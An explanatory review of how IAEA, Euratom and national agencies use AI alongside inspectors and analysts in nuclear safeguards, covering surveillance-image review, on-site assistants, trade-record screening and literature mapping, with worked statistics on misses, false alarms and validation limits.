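# Human-AI Decision Systems in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Monitoring

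## What nuclear monitoring agencies check, and where AI and people divide the work

Nuclear non-proliferation monitoring checks whether states are using nuclear material and technology for weapons they have promised not to build. Inspectors verify material and equipment at facilities and review the records made there, while analysts evaluate documents, images, sensor data and reports away from the facility. Cameras and sensors keep running when nobody is on site, so agencies collect more data than their staff can examine, and they increasingly use software to go through it first. The result is a hybrid decision system, in which software sorts, flags or estimates and a person decides, so the outcome depends on both.

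### The treaty and the two safeguards questions

Most of this monitoring is based on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the treaty, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the five nuclear-weapon states. All other parties agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the technical measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its European counterpart, Euratom, use to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons and are outside the treaty (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*).

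A state meets its Article III duty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then reports its nuclear material, describes its facilities and admits inspectors. Many states also accept an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements of some type in force in mid-2025, and that 144 of them also had an additional protocol.

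Inspectors use safeguards to answer two questions about a state. The first is whether it has diverted declared material, which means taking material it has reported and removing it from peaceful use. To find out, inspectors mainly compare the state's accounts with what they count and measure. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium within a month. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, and for highly enriched uranium the IAEA sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

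Inspectors also look for undeclared activity, which is nuclear work or material that the state should have reported but did not. They have no list to check against. Evidence may come from dust on a wall, a new building in a satellite image or an odd purchase of equipment. In the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, for example, Rafael Grossi said the agency had found uranium particles at three locations that Iran had never declared. Much of the search relies on open-source information, meaning publicly or commercially available material such as publications, trade records and satellite images.

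Each year the IAEA draws a safeguards conclusion from its evidence, which is its formal finding about a state's nuclear material and activities. The scope of the finding depends on what the state has accepted and how far the evaluation has progressed. For 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, a finding that covers both declared material and the possibility of undeclared material. For another 61 states with an additional protocol, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It made the same narrower finding for 31 states without a protocol. It drew no conclusion for 15 states that still had an outdated arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material, which suspends the IAEA's right to verify anything there.

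According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA again reached the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63, but could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

Each conclusion is based on a plan of what to look for. A state evaluation group, a team of IAEA staff assigned to one country, works out the paths by which that state could obtain material for a weapon. For example, the state might divert spent reactor fuel and extract plutonium from it in a hidden plant. According to the IAEA, the group estimates how long each path would take and sorts the paths into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term. Short paths and those that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, get higher detection goals and therefore more verification.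 The group then sets a target for detecting each step on a path and picks the measures to meet it. For undeclared steps, these measures include visits under the additional protocol and desk work at headquarters, where staff collect, validate and analyse information. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its refined version of this method to 45 states.

### Who does the monitoring

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has 180 member states. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and polices it through a separate safeguards department. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) divides the department's work into four processes: collecting and evaluating information, developing an approach for each state or type of facility, carrying out activities in the field and at headquarters, and drawing conclusions. The conclusions go to the Board of Governors, a body of member states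 that decides how to respond.

The European Commission runs a separate safeguards system for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, under a 1957 treaty. Operators of nuclear facilities in the European Union report their material directly to the Commission, whose inspectors check that the operators use it as declared. Euratom's task is thus closer to the first of the IAEA's two questions, the one about declared material, and its inspectors often work alongside the IAEA's at the same sites. The system also covers civil material in France, even though France is a nuclear-weapon state. Argentina and Brazil have a smaller joint body, ABACC, through which inspectors from each country check the other's facilities.

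The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, watches for nuclear explosions and has no role in counting uranium or plutonium. Its treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, so a preparatory commission operates the monitoring network. The network's stations register ground tremors, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A data centre processes the signals automatically, analysts correct the results, and the organisation sends them to its member states, which are responsible for judging whether an event was a nuclear test.

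Some national agencies look for nuclear weapons work in other countries, and others keep track of their own country's nuclear material. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, funds research on detecting weapons work abroad. Angela Sheffield's *Opportunities and Challenges for AI-Enhanced Decision Making in Nuclear Proliferation Detection* lists the decisions this research supports, including establishing the location and nature of a facility, assessing a whole state and planning an intervention. Sheffield adds that the work has to succeed against uncooperative targets, with sparse data scattered over many sources. In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation took over domestic safeguards at the end of 2020, when Euratom safeguards stopped applying there. It inspects British operators and passes their nuclear material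 accounts to the IAEA.

### The workload, the staff and the money

The IAEA's figures for 2025 come from a video at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The table lists them beside the agency's figures for 2020 and 2023. A field verification may be an inspection, a check of a facility's design against the plans the state submitted, or a visit under the additional protocol.

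| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 2,856 | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Samples collected | 949 | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,530 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,264 | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |
| Seals verified | 23,600 | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |

Field work has stayed roughly level, while the number of satellite images has more than doubled. A team of analysts could still read 2,800 images a year without help, since that is about eight a day. Camera footage and open-source material are harder to review without help, because nearly 1,400 cameras record throughout the year and open-source material has no natural limit. Counts of equipment and images are therefore a poor measure of how much reviewing there is to do.

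The staff is small relative to this workload. The IAEA's safeguards department had around 870 people in 2021, according to an agency publication, including about 275 inspectors who regularly travelled to sites. If the number of inspectors has not changed much since, the 2025 workload averages about 11 verifications and close to 90 seals per inspector. The actual figures are higher because inspectors often travel in teams.

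Funding is also tight. The IAEA budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2025 and plans the same amount for 2026, or 39 percent of its operational regular budget. The agency's formula called for a 3.8 percent increase to keep up with prices, but member states declined to grant it. Another €40 million of operational verification work for 2026 has no regular funding and depends on voluntary contributions. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts states' unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the IAEA had assessed for 2025.

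The agency says it is turning to AI because of this squeeze. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI that make safeguards more efficient and therefore more effective. A companion project is meant to bring the department's scattered data onto one platform so that software can search all of it at once.

### Four stages, and three ways to share them

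A hybrid decision system works in four stages: collection, sorting, review and conclusion. For example, a camera above a spent fuel pond collects images around the clock. Software sorts them and flags those that show movement for an inspector, who reviews them against what the operator said would happen that week. The inspector's findings go into the evaluation of the state and eventually into the annual conclusion.

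Software and people can both make two kinds of error. A miss is a relevant item that the software does not flag or the person does not recognise. A false alarm is an irrelevant item that the software flags or the person judges relevant. How much trouble each error causes depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are relevant, which is very low in this field.

Suppose the camera has taken 10,000 images, and ten of them show something an inspector should look into, a base rate of 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the software misses one relevant image in ten and raises a false alarm on one irrelevant image in a hundred. It flags nine of the ten relevant images and about 100 of the 9,990 others. The inspector now has about 109 images to look at instead of 10,000, but only about one in twelve is relevant. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images had been relevant, the same software would have produced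 900 correct flags and 90 false ones, so ten flags in eleven would have been correct.

The general rule is short. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of relevant items that the software flags and f for the share of irrelevant items that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When b is tiny, false alarms outnumber the real detections unless f is tiny too. A developer who reports that a program is "99 percent accurate" therefore tells an inspector very little about whether a given alarm is real.

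In the camera example, the software filters the images and an inspector reviews the ones it flags. This is the most obvious way to save labour, but the inspector never sees the other 9,891 images, one of which is relevant. The inspector can also fail to recognise a relevant image that was flagged. If that happens one time in ten, the software and inspector together find about eight of the ten relevant images, fewer than the nine the software flagged. But the inspector rejects nearly all the false alarms. These figures assume that people check flagged images as carefully as any others. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can make that assumption false.

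In a second arrangement, a person and a machine judge the same material separately, and the agency combines their results. Suppose the inspector looks at all 10,000 images and has the same error rates as the software. If the agency follows up every image that either of them marks, it loses a relevant image only when both miss it, which happens one time in a hundred. However, it also gets about 200 false alarms and saves no labour. If it follows up only the images that both mark, it again finds only eight in ten relevant images. These figures hold only if the two make their mistakes independently. If both misjudge the same blurred images, the second opinion adds nothing. When the judgement is a probability, such as the chance that a state will test a weapon within a year, the agency can average the person's estimate with the machine's.

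In the last arrangement, a person asks questions and the machine answers them. An analyst might ask a language model, software that produces text in reply to written questions, which papers from a certain institute deal with uranium enrichment. Misses and false alarms also occur here, since the answer can leave out an important paper or include one that is irrelevant or does not exist. The analyst can catch a wrong inclusion by trying to open the paper, but cannot detect an omission from the answer alone. To measure how often the model omits papers, a tester needs a collection of documents in which people have already marked everything it should find.

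## Reviewing surveillance video and assisting inspectors on site

The cameras in nuclear facilities mostly take still images at set intervals instead of filming continuously. An inspectorate picks an interval shorter than the time an operator would need to move the item of interest, such as a cask (a heavy shielded container) of spent fuel, so any removal should appear in at least one image. Intervals vary between facilities, but if every camera took one image every five minutes, the nearly 1,400 IAEA cameras that Xinhua reported for 2025 would take about 147 million images a year.

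### How inspectors reviewed footage before

Very few of these images matter for safeguards, so inspectors have long used software to find the ones worth looking at. The usual method, according to *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries*, is scene change detection within "areas of interest". An inspector outlines part of the picture, such as the edge of a spent fuel pond or the door a cask would have to leave through. The software measures how much that area changes between successive images and marks an event if the change exceeds a threshold. The inspector then looks at the images around that moment, works out what happened and compares it with the operator's declaration.

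Software that detects changes between images works well enough where the process is regular, but it measures only the amount of change, not the cause. A worker walking past or a lamp coming on can change as many pixels as a cask does. Raising the threshold removes some of these false alarms but makes the software more likely to miss a cask that is far from the camera or partly hidden.

For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed surveillance video in a program called the General Advanced Review Software. In *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) describe the successor that the IAEA and Euratom have developed. NGSR plays synchronised images from several cameras, so an inspector can follow a cask from one area to the next. It also has better motion detection, and inspectors can save a half-finished review and produce a fuller report. In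 acceptance tests, a cross section of IAEA inspectors confirmed that it had the features they needed, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that it would significantly shorten reviews. The developers built it so that they could add machine learning later.

### Why ready-made models do not fit

The obvious improvement is software that recognises what moved. Programs that recognise cars, people and animals are widely available, but the ordinary photographs used to train them do not show spent fuel casks. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* that no pretrained models exist for the relevant objects. The objects and activities also differ greatly between facilities, so a model that works at one reactor may be useless at a fuel plant.

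Developers usually solve this by collecting thousands of examples and paying people to label them, which is hard to do here. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, by Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, explains that an inspectorate cannot send its images to an outside labelling company because the images are sensitive. Its own inspectors would have to label them, and the software is supposed to save those inspectors time.

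Some researchers have tried to overcome the shortage with computer-generated images. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built a dataset called Limbo, which mixes real and computer-generated images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* presents the dataset as a response to the scarcity of openly available images of such objects. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* proposes combining pretrained models, synthetic data and a small number of real images, and reports promising results from first laboratory experiments. Generated images are only useful, though, if they resemble what the camera will record, including glare, clutter and odd angles.

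### How the Next Generation Model Trainer works

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, took a different approach with its Next Generation Model Trainer. Inspectors use the tool to train many small models on real footage, one for each camera and area of interest. Each model answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a cask is on the transfer platform.

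The first component is a vision network pretrained on a large, general collection of pictures. It turns an image into a list of numbers that describe the image's shapes and textures. Two images of a cask on the platform should produce similar lists, and an image of the empty platform should produce a different one, even if the network has never seen a cask before.

A small classifier then turns the list into a yes or a no. In the simplest kind of classifier, each number in the list has a weight. If x is the list, w the weights and c a constant, the score is

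p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c)).

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the software flags the image if it exceeds a chosen threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the inspector's labels. This kind of classifier needs perhaps a thousand weights, while a vision network can have many millions, so the classifier can learn from far fewer examples.

Someone still has to find those examples, and the low base rate makes that difficult. In the earlier case, where ten of 10,000 images are relevant, an inspector who labelled 200 images at random would find no relevant ones about four times in five. The tool therefore uses active learning, in which the software selects the images whose labels would improve the classifier most. A common rule is to pick images with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. The inspector labels a few, the software retrains the classifier,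 and the cycle repeats.

With label propagation, the software copies each of these answers from one image to others that closely resemble it. If a cask stands on the platform for three hours and the camera takes an image every five minutes, one answer from the inspector can label all 36 images. But a wrong answer can mislabel all 36, and training on 36 nearly identical images improves the classifier little more than training on one.

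Once a model is ready, it marks the periods when a relevant activity may have taken place, and the inspector reviews them. In this filtering arrangement, the inspector sees mainly what the software has flagged. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues argue for their interactive workflow partly because it leaves the inspector in control of what each model learns.

Training a separate model for every camera makes each task easier, because the background hardly changes and the model has only one thing to recognise. It also leaves many models to maintain. If someone moves a camera, changes the lighting or introduces a new type of cask, the inspectorate has to check whether the model still works.

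A more serious difficulty is that nearly all the footage available to train the classifier shows routine, declared activity. An operator who wanted to divert fuel might use an unfamiliar container or an unusual route. Simple change detection would probably flag that movement, because it flags almost anything that moves, but a classifier trained on ordinary casks might give it a low score. Active learning may not help, since a tool that selects images the classifier is uncertain about will skip one it confidently rejects. The classifier may therefore improve precision but miss the rare event that safeguards exist to detect. Tests that use only routine cask movements would not show whether this happens.

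### From 700 events to 11

Casado-Coscolla and colleagues tested the tool in a validation campaign at the nuclear inspectorates. Their team included staff of the IAEA and of the Commission's energy directorate, which carries out Euratom inspections. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports the best-known result, a 98 percent cut in the number of events for manual review in a six-month period, from 700 to 11. The centre adds that the tool is "still spotting everything that matters".

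The 98 percent figure measures workload, and by that measure it is impressive. If an inspector needed two minutes per event, reviewing 700 events would take about 23 hours, while reviewing 11 would take 22 minutes. Some of the time saved goes into labelling data and training and validating the models, which the Joint Research Centre describes as quick initial training followed by lengthy testing with inspectors. The centre also says that the tool "can" achieve this cut, so 98 percent is not necessarily the average across all cameras.

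The second claim is about misses, and the drop from 700 events to 11 is no evidence for it, because a program that picked 11 events at random would achieve the same 98 percent reduction. The software might flag all four of four relevant events along with seven false alarms, or nine of twelve relevant events along with two false alarms. The inspector gets 11 events in both cases, but in the second the software has missed a quarter of the relevant ones.

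Testing the claim requires knowing how many relevant events there were and how many the software found. The Joint Research Centre gives neither number in its account. Even if the software found every relevant event, a small number of events could still leave a lot of uncertainty, which is easy to calculate.

Let m be the miss rate, the share of relevant events that the software fails to flag, and suppose that the software finds or misses each event independently of the others. The chance that it finds all n events in a test is then (1 − m)^n. If m is large, a perfect score is unlikely. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of m at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

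(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table shows the limit for tests of different sizes. For larger tests, dividing three by n gives nearly the same answer.

| Relevant events in the test, all found | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the Model Trainer. The 11 in the first row is not a result from the validation, because the 11 events left for review there are flags, and some may be false alarms. The row does show how little a short test can establish, since a tool that finds all of 11 relevant events could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in four.

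The independence assumption also tends to make the limits too optimistic. If a camera records the same crane lifting the same type of cask in the same light 11 times, the software has passed something closer to one test than 11. The single-camera design also slows testing. Even if all 11 flagged events were relevant, a camera with that much activity would need almost 14 years to record 300. An inspectorate can reach that number sooner by pooling results from many cameras, but it then learns only the average miss rate, which could be low even if one model is bad. The inspectorate could also use old footage or stage movements for the test, including some that look nothing like the routine.

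Inspectors could also check a sample of the events the software rejected, but this provides limited assurance. Suppose an inspector randomly checked 100 of the 689 events set aside in the Joint Research Centre's example and found nothing relevant. At the same 95 percent confidence, as many as 18 relevant events could remain among the other 589, which is more than the total number flagged. To be more certain, inspectors would have to review all 700 events without seeing the software's classifications, at least during validation. Even then, they would miss any movement that the original change detection had not marked, unless they also compared the footage with the operator's declarations or looked through the unmarked images.

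Missing an event in the video does not necessarily mean missing a diversion. A cask usually passes more than one camera, so a second model may detect what the first one missed, and inspectors also have seals, measurements and the operator's accounts. Video review still depends on genuine images, because no classifier can detect a cask if someone has replaced the footage that showed it.

The Joint Research Centre reported in May 2026 that Euratom inspectors were rolling the tool out at nuclear installations across the European Union. It describes the tool as an addition to established safeguards practices and says inspectors keep full control over the outcome of a review. They can exercise that control over the rejected events only if they look at some of them, so it matters how often they do.

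### Deep learning at the IAEA

The IAEA has been developing its own models for use inside NGSR, starting with the detection of spent fuel casks. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* describes a first trial with Sandia and Brookhaven, another US national laboratory. The team hand-labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras in five nuclear facilities and used them to train and test YOLOv3, a neural network that draws a labelled box around each object it detects. This approach is more general than the Model Trainer's because one network has to recognise casks in images from many cameras.

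*Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean average precision of 92.9 percent for finding casks in 475 surveillance images. To calculate this measure, testers vary the detection threshold and, at each setting, record precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the software finds). They then plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, which is 100 percent for a perfect detector. If there are several types of object, they average the areas.

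The 92.9 percent score combines misses and false alarms over many thresholds, while an inspector works with one, so it does not imply a miss rate of 7.1 percent. The score is also based on detecting objects in single images. A cask that takes an hour to cross a hall appears in a dozen images at five-minute intervals, and the software needs to recognise it in only one of them to flag the event. In this respect the score may understate how useful the detector is.

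Testing on images chosen because they contain casks may overstate how well the detector will perform in everyday use. Casks are much rarer in raw footage, so a larger share of the detector's flags will be false. Testers also have to avoid putting nearly identical images from the same camera in both the training and test sets, or the detector can score well by recognising scenes it has already seen.

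Recognising a cask is only part of the job, because inspectors want to know where it went. Thomas and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network, a type that processes images in sequence, on video clips from reactor areas, and had initial success in detecting when a cask entered or left a pool. Inspectors may have to wait a long time while the models run. Many cameras send their data to Vienna remotely, so the team proposed running the models as the data arrives, to have the results ready before an inspector opens the review.

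By 2024 this had become a working system for reviewing spent fuel transfers. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes models that follow casks from the spent fuel pond to dry storage at CANDU plants. Operators refuel these Canadian-designed reactors while they are running, and reviewing their cask transfers is particularly burdensome for inspectors. Dedicated servers process the remote camera data automatically. NGSR then displays the flagged events and can fill in a report template with a list of predefined activities, which the inspector analyses and interprets.

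In tests, Thomas and colleagues found the models' detection accuracy "far superior" to that of the usual motion detection. This is good evidence that the models would save time, because false alarms are the main weakness of motion detection. It is weaker evidence about misses because, as with the Model Trainer, the comparison is with motion detection, which produces many useless events but is hard to evade. The prefilled template saves typing but could introduce automation bias, since an inspector who starts from a completed list may look less hard for something that is not on it.

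Newer work does not need a fixed list of objects. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a toolkit that uses multimodal foundation models, which are large pretrained models that handle both images and text. Such a model can turn images and written phrases into comparable lists of numbers, so software can rank images by how closely they match a phrase. An inspector could search for "truck next to the storage building" without first labelling any trucks. The team tried the toolkit during a training exercise that produced images typical of safeguards work. The software processed the images overnight, and participants saw the results on the last day.

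Puyleart and colleagues report that participants liked the text prompts, but this does not show how many relevant images a search misses. The method could help inspectors find an unusual container or route that a cask classifier might ignore. Experts at an IAEA workshop in January 2025 had the same hope, and their suggestions, listed in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, include exploring multimodal models to detect unexpected movements in surveillance data. However, an inspector using text prompts still has to think of the right phrase, which is difficult for something unexpected.

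The IAEA says that AI is already making the review of surveillance footage more efficient, but that it cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reports that Grossi, speaking at the symposium, included the analysis of surveillance footage among the things happening now and said that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right". Further progress depends partly on donors. In January 2026 the IAEA listed AI tools for verification among the 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support. The list also includes new kinds of camera, such as ones that do not rely on ordinary light.

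### Help for inspectors on site

Inspectors on site count items, read serial numbers, check seals, take notes and look up records, often for hours at a stretch. Much of this is tedious, and people make mistakes when they are bored or tired. Sandia has developed an assistant for these tasks called Inspecta, which has a digital and a robotic part. *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* (Shoman, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to free inspectors for the parts of an inspection that need a person.

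The machine learning runs on the device itself. This matters because an inspector inside a nuclear facility often has no network connection, and the operator would not want recordings to leave the building. *AI/ML applications for Nuclear Material and Control at snl* (Evans, 2024) lists the main functions: reading printed text from images, recognising and producing speech, and retrieving information. An inspector wearing gloves could then dictate a note or ask for a record without putting down a tool.

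Sandia has demonstrated the prototype mainly on seals. An inspector who checks a seal has to confirm that it is the right one and that nobody has opened or replaced it. Software can help with the first part by reading the seal's number and comparing it with the list of expected seals. Misreading a digit is fairly harmless, because the number will normally fail to match and the inspector will look again. At a misreading rate of 1 percent, inspectors would have had to look again at about 240 of the more than 24,000 seals that the IAEA verified in 2025. It would be dangerous if the software misread a wrong seal's number as the expected one, but this is much less likely.

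A matching number does not show that a seal is intact. Someone could have opened the seal or replaced it with a copy, so the inspector also has to examine the seal itself. A busy inspector might skip this examination if an assistant reports matches quickly and reliably. To test for that, researchers would need to give inspectors some damaged or copied seals with correct numbers and compare how many they catch with and without the assistant.

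Inspecta was still a research system when Sandia described it in 2024. After two and a half years of work, Shoman and colleagues had demonstrated its functions at laboratory scale and reported early successes with seal examination, information recall and note taking. Such a device is harder to use in a real facility, where machinery can drown out speech, seals can be in dark corners, and inspectors speak English with many different accents.

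## Searching trade records, publications and satellite images for undeclared activity

A surveillance camera is useful because inspectors know where the fuel is and which door it would have to leave through. Analysts looking for undeclared activity have no such starting point, and there may be nothing to find. They have to infer a hidden programme from indirect signs, such as purchases of specialised equipment, research on sensitive subjects, new construction, heat from a building that should be cold, or trucks visiting a site with no obvious purpose. Each sign also has innocent explanations. A precision lathe, for example, can make parts for pumps as well as for uranium centrifuges.

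Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi (2018), in *Open Source Analysis*, compare the search for undeclared activity with an ordinary measurement. An inspector who weighs a container of uranium never learns its exact weight, but knows that it has one. An analyst searching for a hidden programme does not know whether it exists or what form it takes, so cannot choose the best method for finding it. Very little of the material analysts collect is relevant, and a state can suppress or disguise many of the signs.

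When a search finds nothing, it is hard to judge how strongly that suggests there is no undeclared activity. According to Pabian and colleagues, an agency would need to know which signs each activity leaves, how well its tools detect them, and how much of the territory and data its staff can cover. The IAEA's "Physical Model" contains some information on the signs, but the other two are largely unknown. This uncertainty affects the IAEA's broader conclusion, which depends partly on finding no indication of undeclared activity.

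Pabian and colleagues, for example, combined a single Iranian news report with satellite images, some free on Google Earth, to locate a nuclear waste facility at Anarak, Iran. Nearby they found a small new ore-processing plant next to a reactivated mine. The plant was potentially relevant to safeguards because the mine was known to contain uranium. But the mine also contained copper, nickel and cobalt, so there were ordinary reasons to process its ore.

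### Ranking companies by what they buy

The Anarak search began with a lucky news report. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a more systematic attempt to find suspicious buyers in trade records. Two US non-profits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), ran the two-year pilot project.

The project used bills of lading, shipping documents that name the sender, the recipient and the goods. Official trade statistics can show how many lathes a country imported, while bills of lading can show which company received them. C4ADS held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers.

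To find new companies, the team looked at trading partners rather than searching trade records for controlled goods. Searching for goods was of little use because the product categories in the records are too broad, so a controlled valve and an ordinary one can have the same code. Analysts began with companies that governments had publicly linked to a nuclear programme and identified all their foreign suppliers. They then looked for other companies in the original country that bought from the same suppliers.

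C4ADS tried this on Pakistan in 2019. It started with 55 companies and organisations that the US or Japanese government had identified, and used records of 36,000 shipments to find 3,080 others. During the research, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to at least six that C4ADS had rated particularly high risk, by adding them to its Entity List. Six is 0.2 percent of 3,080, which suggests that sharing a supplier is a weak sign by itself. Analysts did most of the useful narrowing afterwards, by examining the network and investigating individual companies.

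This took a lot of labour, so the team tried two kinds of machine learning. The simpler one dealt with the fact that the same company can appear under many names. Software can easily match "Big Technology Electronics Company" to "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd.", but "Big Tech Electric" is harder. The team trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each shipment, to also use details such as addresses, goods and trading partners.

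The training method, positive-unlabelled learning, suits data in which only some of the positive examples have been identified. The team knew that some shipments belonged to listed companies, but some of the others came from the same companies under unrecognised names. The method therefore treats all the other shipments as unlabelled instead of as negative examples.

The model flagged up to twice as many shipments by known companies as the conventional screen did, adding 12,000 shipments, and saved about 200 hours of data preparation. The detailed results show the doubling in shipments, although the executive summary describes it as twice as many "potentially high-risk entities". In one weekly update, the model flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments. Analysts reviewed them in about an hour and found two false alarms, so 96 percent of the flags were correct. The manual screen had missed several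 of the flagged shipments. The model did well at recognising companies already on a list, but Arterburn and colleagues found that it did not perform well at identifying new ones.

### How the autoencoder ranked shipments

To find unfamiliar companies, the team used an autoencoder. This type of neural network compresses its input into a shorter code and then tries to rebuild the original from it. If a shipment's details are the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and the rebuilt version is y₁, y₂ and so on, a common measure of the reconstruction error is

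E = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …

Training adjusts the network to keep this error small. Because the code is short, the network has to rely on patterns that are common in the training data. It therefore rebuilds typical shipments accurately but unusual ones badly.

The team trained the network on all shipments except those by companies with reported links to the country's weapons programme. It then ran the network on all shipments, including the excluded ones, and ranked them by error. Analysts looked for other shipments with errors as high as those of the known companies' shipments.

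This design has two weaknesses. Companies that nobody has caught remain in the "normal" training data, so the network may learn to rebuild their shipments well. The known companies' shipments may also have high errors partly because the network never trained on them. Arterburn and colleagues could have checked for this by also holding back some ordinary shipments and comparing the errors, but they describe no such comparison.

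The model used 4.3 million rows of trade data to produce 50 new leads for analysts to review. During the project, the US government added at least four of the companies it had ranked highly to the Entity List. If each lead was a different company, at least 8 percent were added. That is a high yield from so much data, but it does not measure how often the model was right. Arterburn and colleagues do not report how many leads analysts confirmed or dismissed. Some of the remaining companies may be innocent, and others may be involved in proliferation but unlisted, because governments do not know or publish everything.

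The Entity List is also an imperfect check, because the US government may have used some of the same trade records, in which case its decisions would not be independent confirmation. The project's headline figure of at least ten identified entities later listed is the sum of the six from Pakistan and the four from the autoencoder. Most of the ten therefore seem to have come from the labour-intensive network analysis.

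Arterburn and colleagues recommended that governments and international bodies build public data into their monitoring, verification and export controls, and use machine learning to handle the volume. They also called for partnerships that share data and expertise, and for future non-proliferation agreements to use company-level trade records. In their account, the models' outputs still need review by experts who can tell whether an odd shipment has an ordinary explanation.

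### A map of nuclear expertise

Trade records show what an organisation buys, and publications can show what its scientists know. EXPERT, a project at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), tries to map nuclear expertise from scientific literature. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (Glenski, Ayton et al., 2022) describes what the team had built by then and what it still planned.

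Glenski and colleagues searched nine sources, including Scopus, the Web of Science and Google Scholar, for 638 nuclear terms in English, Russian, Korean and Arabic. They processed more than four terabytes of text. Many matches were irrelevant, since a word like "radiation" is as common in medicine as in weapons research. Software grouped the papers by topic, and experts identified the topics unrelated to nuclear technology. Removing those papers cut the four largest collections by between 41 and 78 percent. The team also dropped one source, the biology archive bioRxiv, entirely. They do not say how many relevant papers the filter removed.

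The software builds two kinds of graph (networks of points and links) from the remaining papers. A content graph links concepts that appear together, such as a material and a method for processing it. A context graph links papers to their authors, institutions, funders, journals and countries. Because the papers have dates, an analyst can see how the links change, for example when a scientist starts working with a new institute.

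The map is wrong if the software confuses two scientists with the same name or splits one scientist into several. The software uses similar spellings, shared co-authors and shared institutions to group names that may belong to one person, and an analyst decides whether they do. Checking every pair in a group of n names would take n(n − 1)/2 decisions, so the tool shows the analyst only a chain of n − 1 links that connects all the names. If the analyst confirms every link, all the names must belong to the same person. For 20 names, this reduces 190 decisions to 19, but one mistaken approval can merge two people.

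The team also built a method for comparing how countries use a term over time. It trained language models on papers linked to India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, year by year, and checked which words were similar in each model. In Iran-linked papers, "denuclearization" was close to "warhead" and "deterrence" around the time Iran and other states adopted the 2015 nuclear deal, but not after the deal took effect. This may reflect a change in what Iranian scientists were discussing, but the evidence is weak because other words on the list of similar words, such as "reinstallation" and "immobilization", share little with "denuclearization" except their form.

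The search terms were also not translated into Persian, Urdu or Hindi, although Iran, Pakistan and India are among the six countries. A paper in one of those languages may be missing from the map unless it has an English title or abstract.

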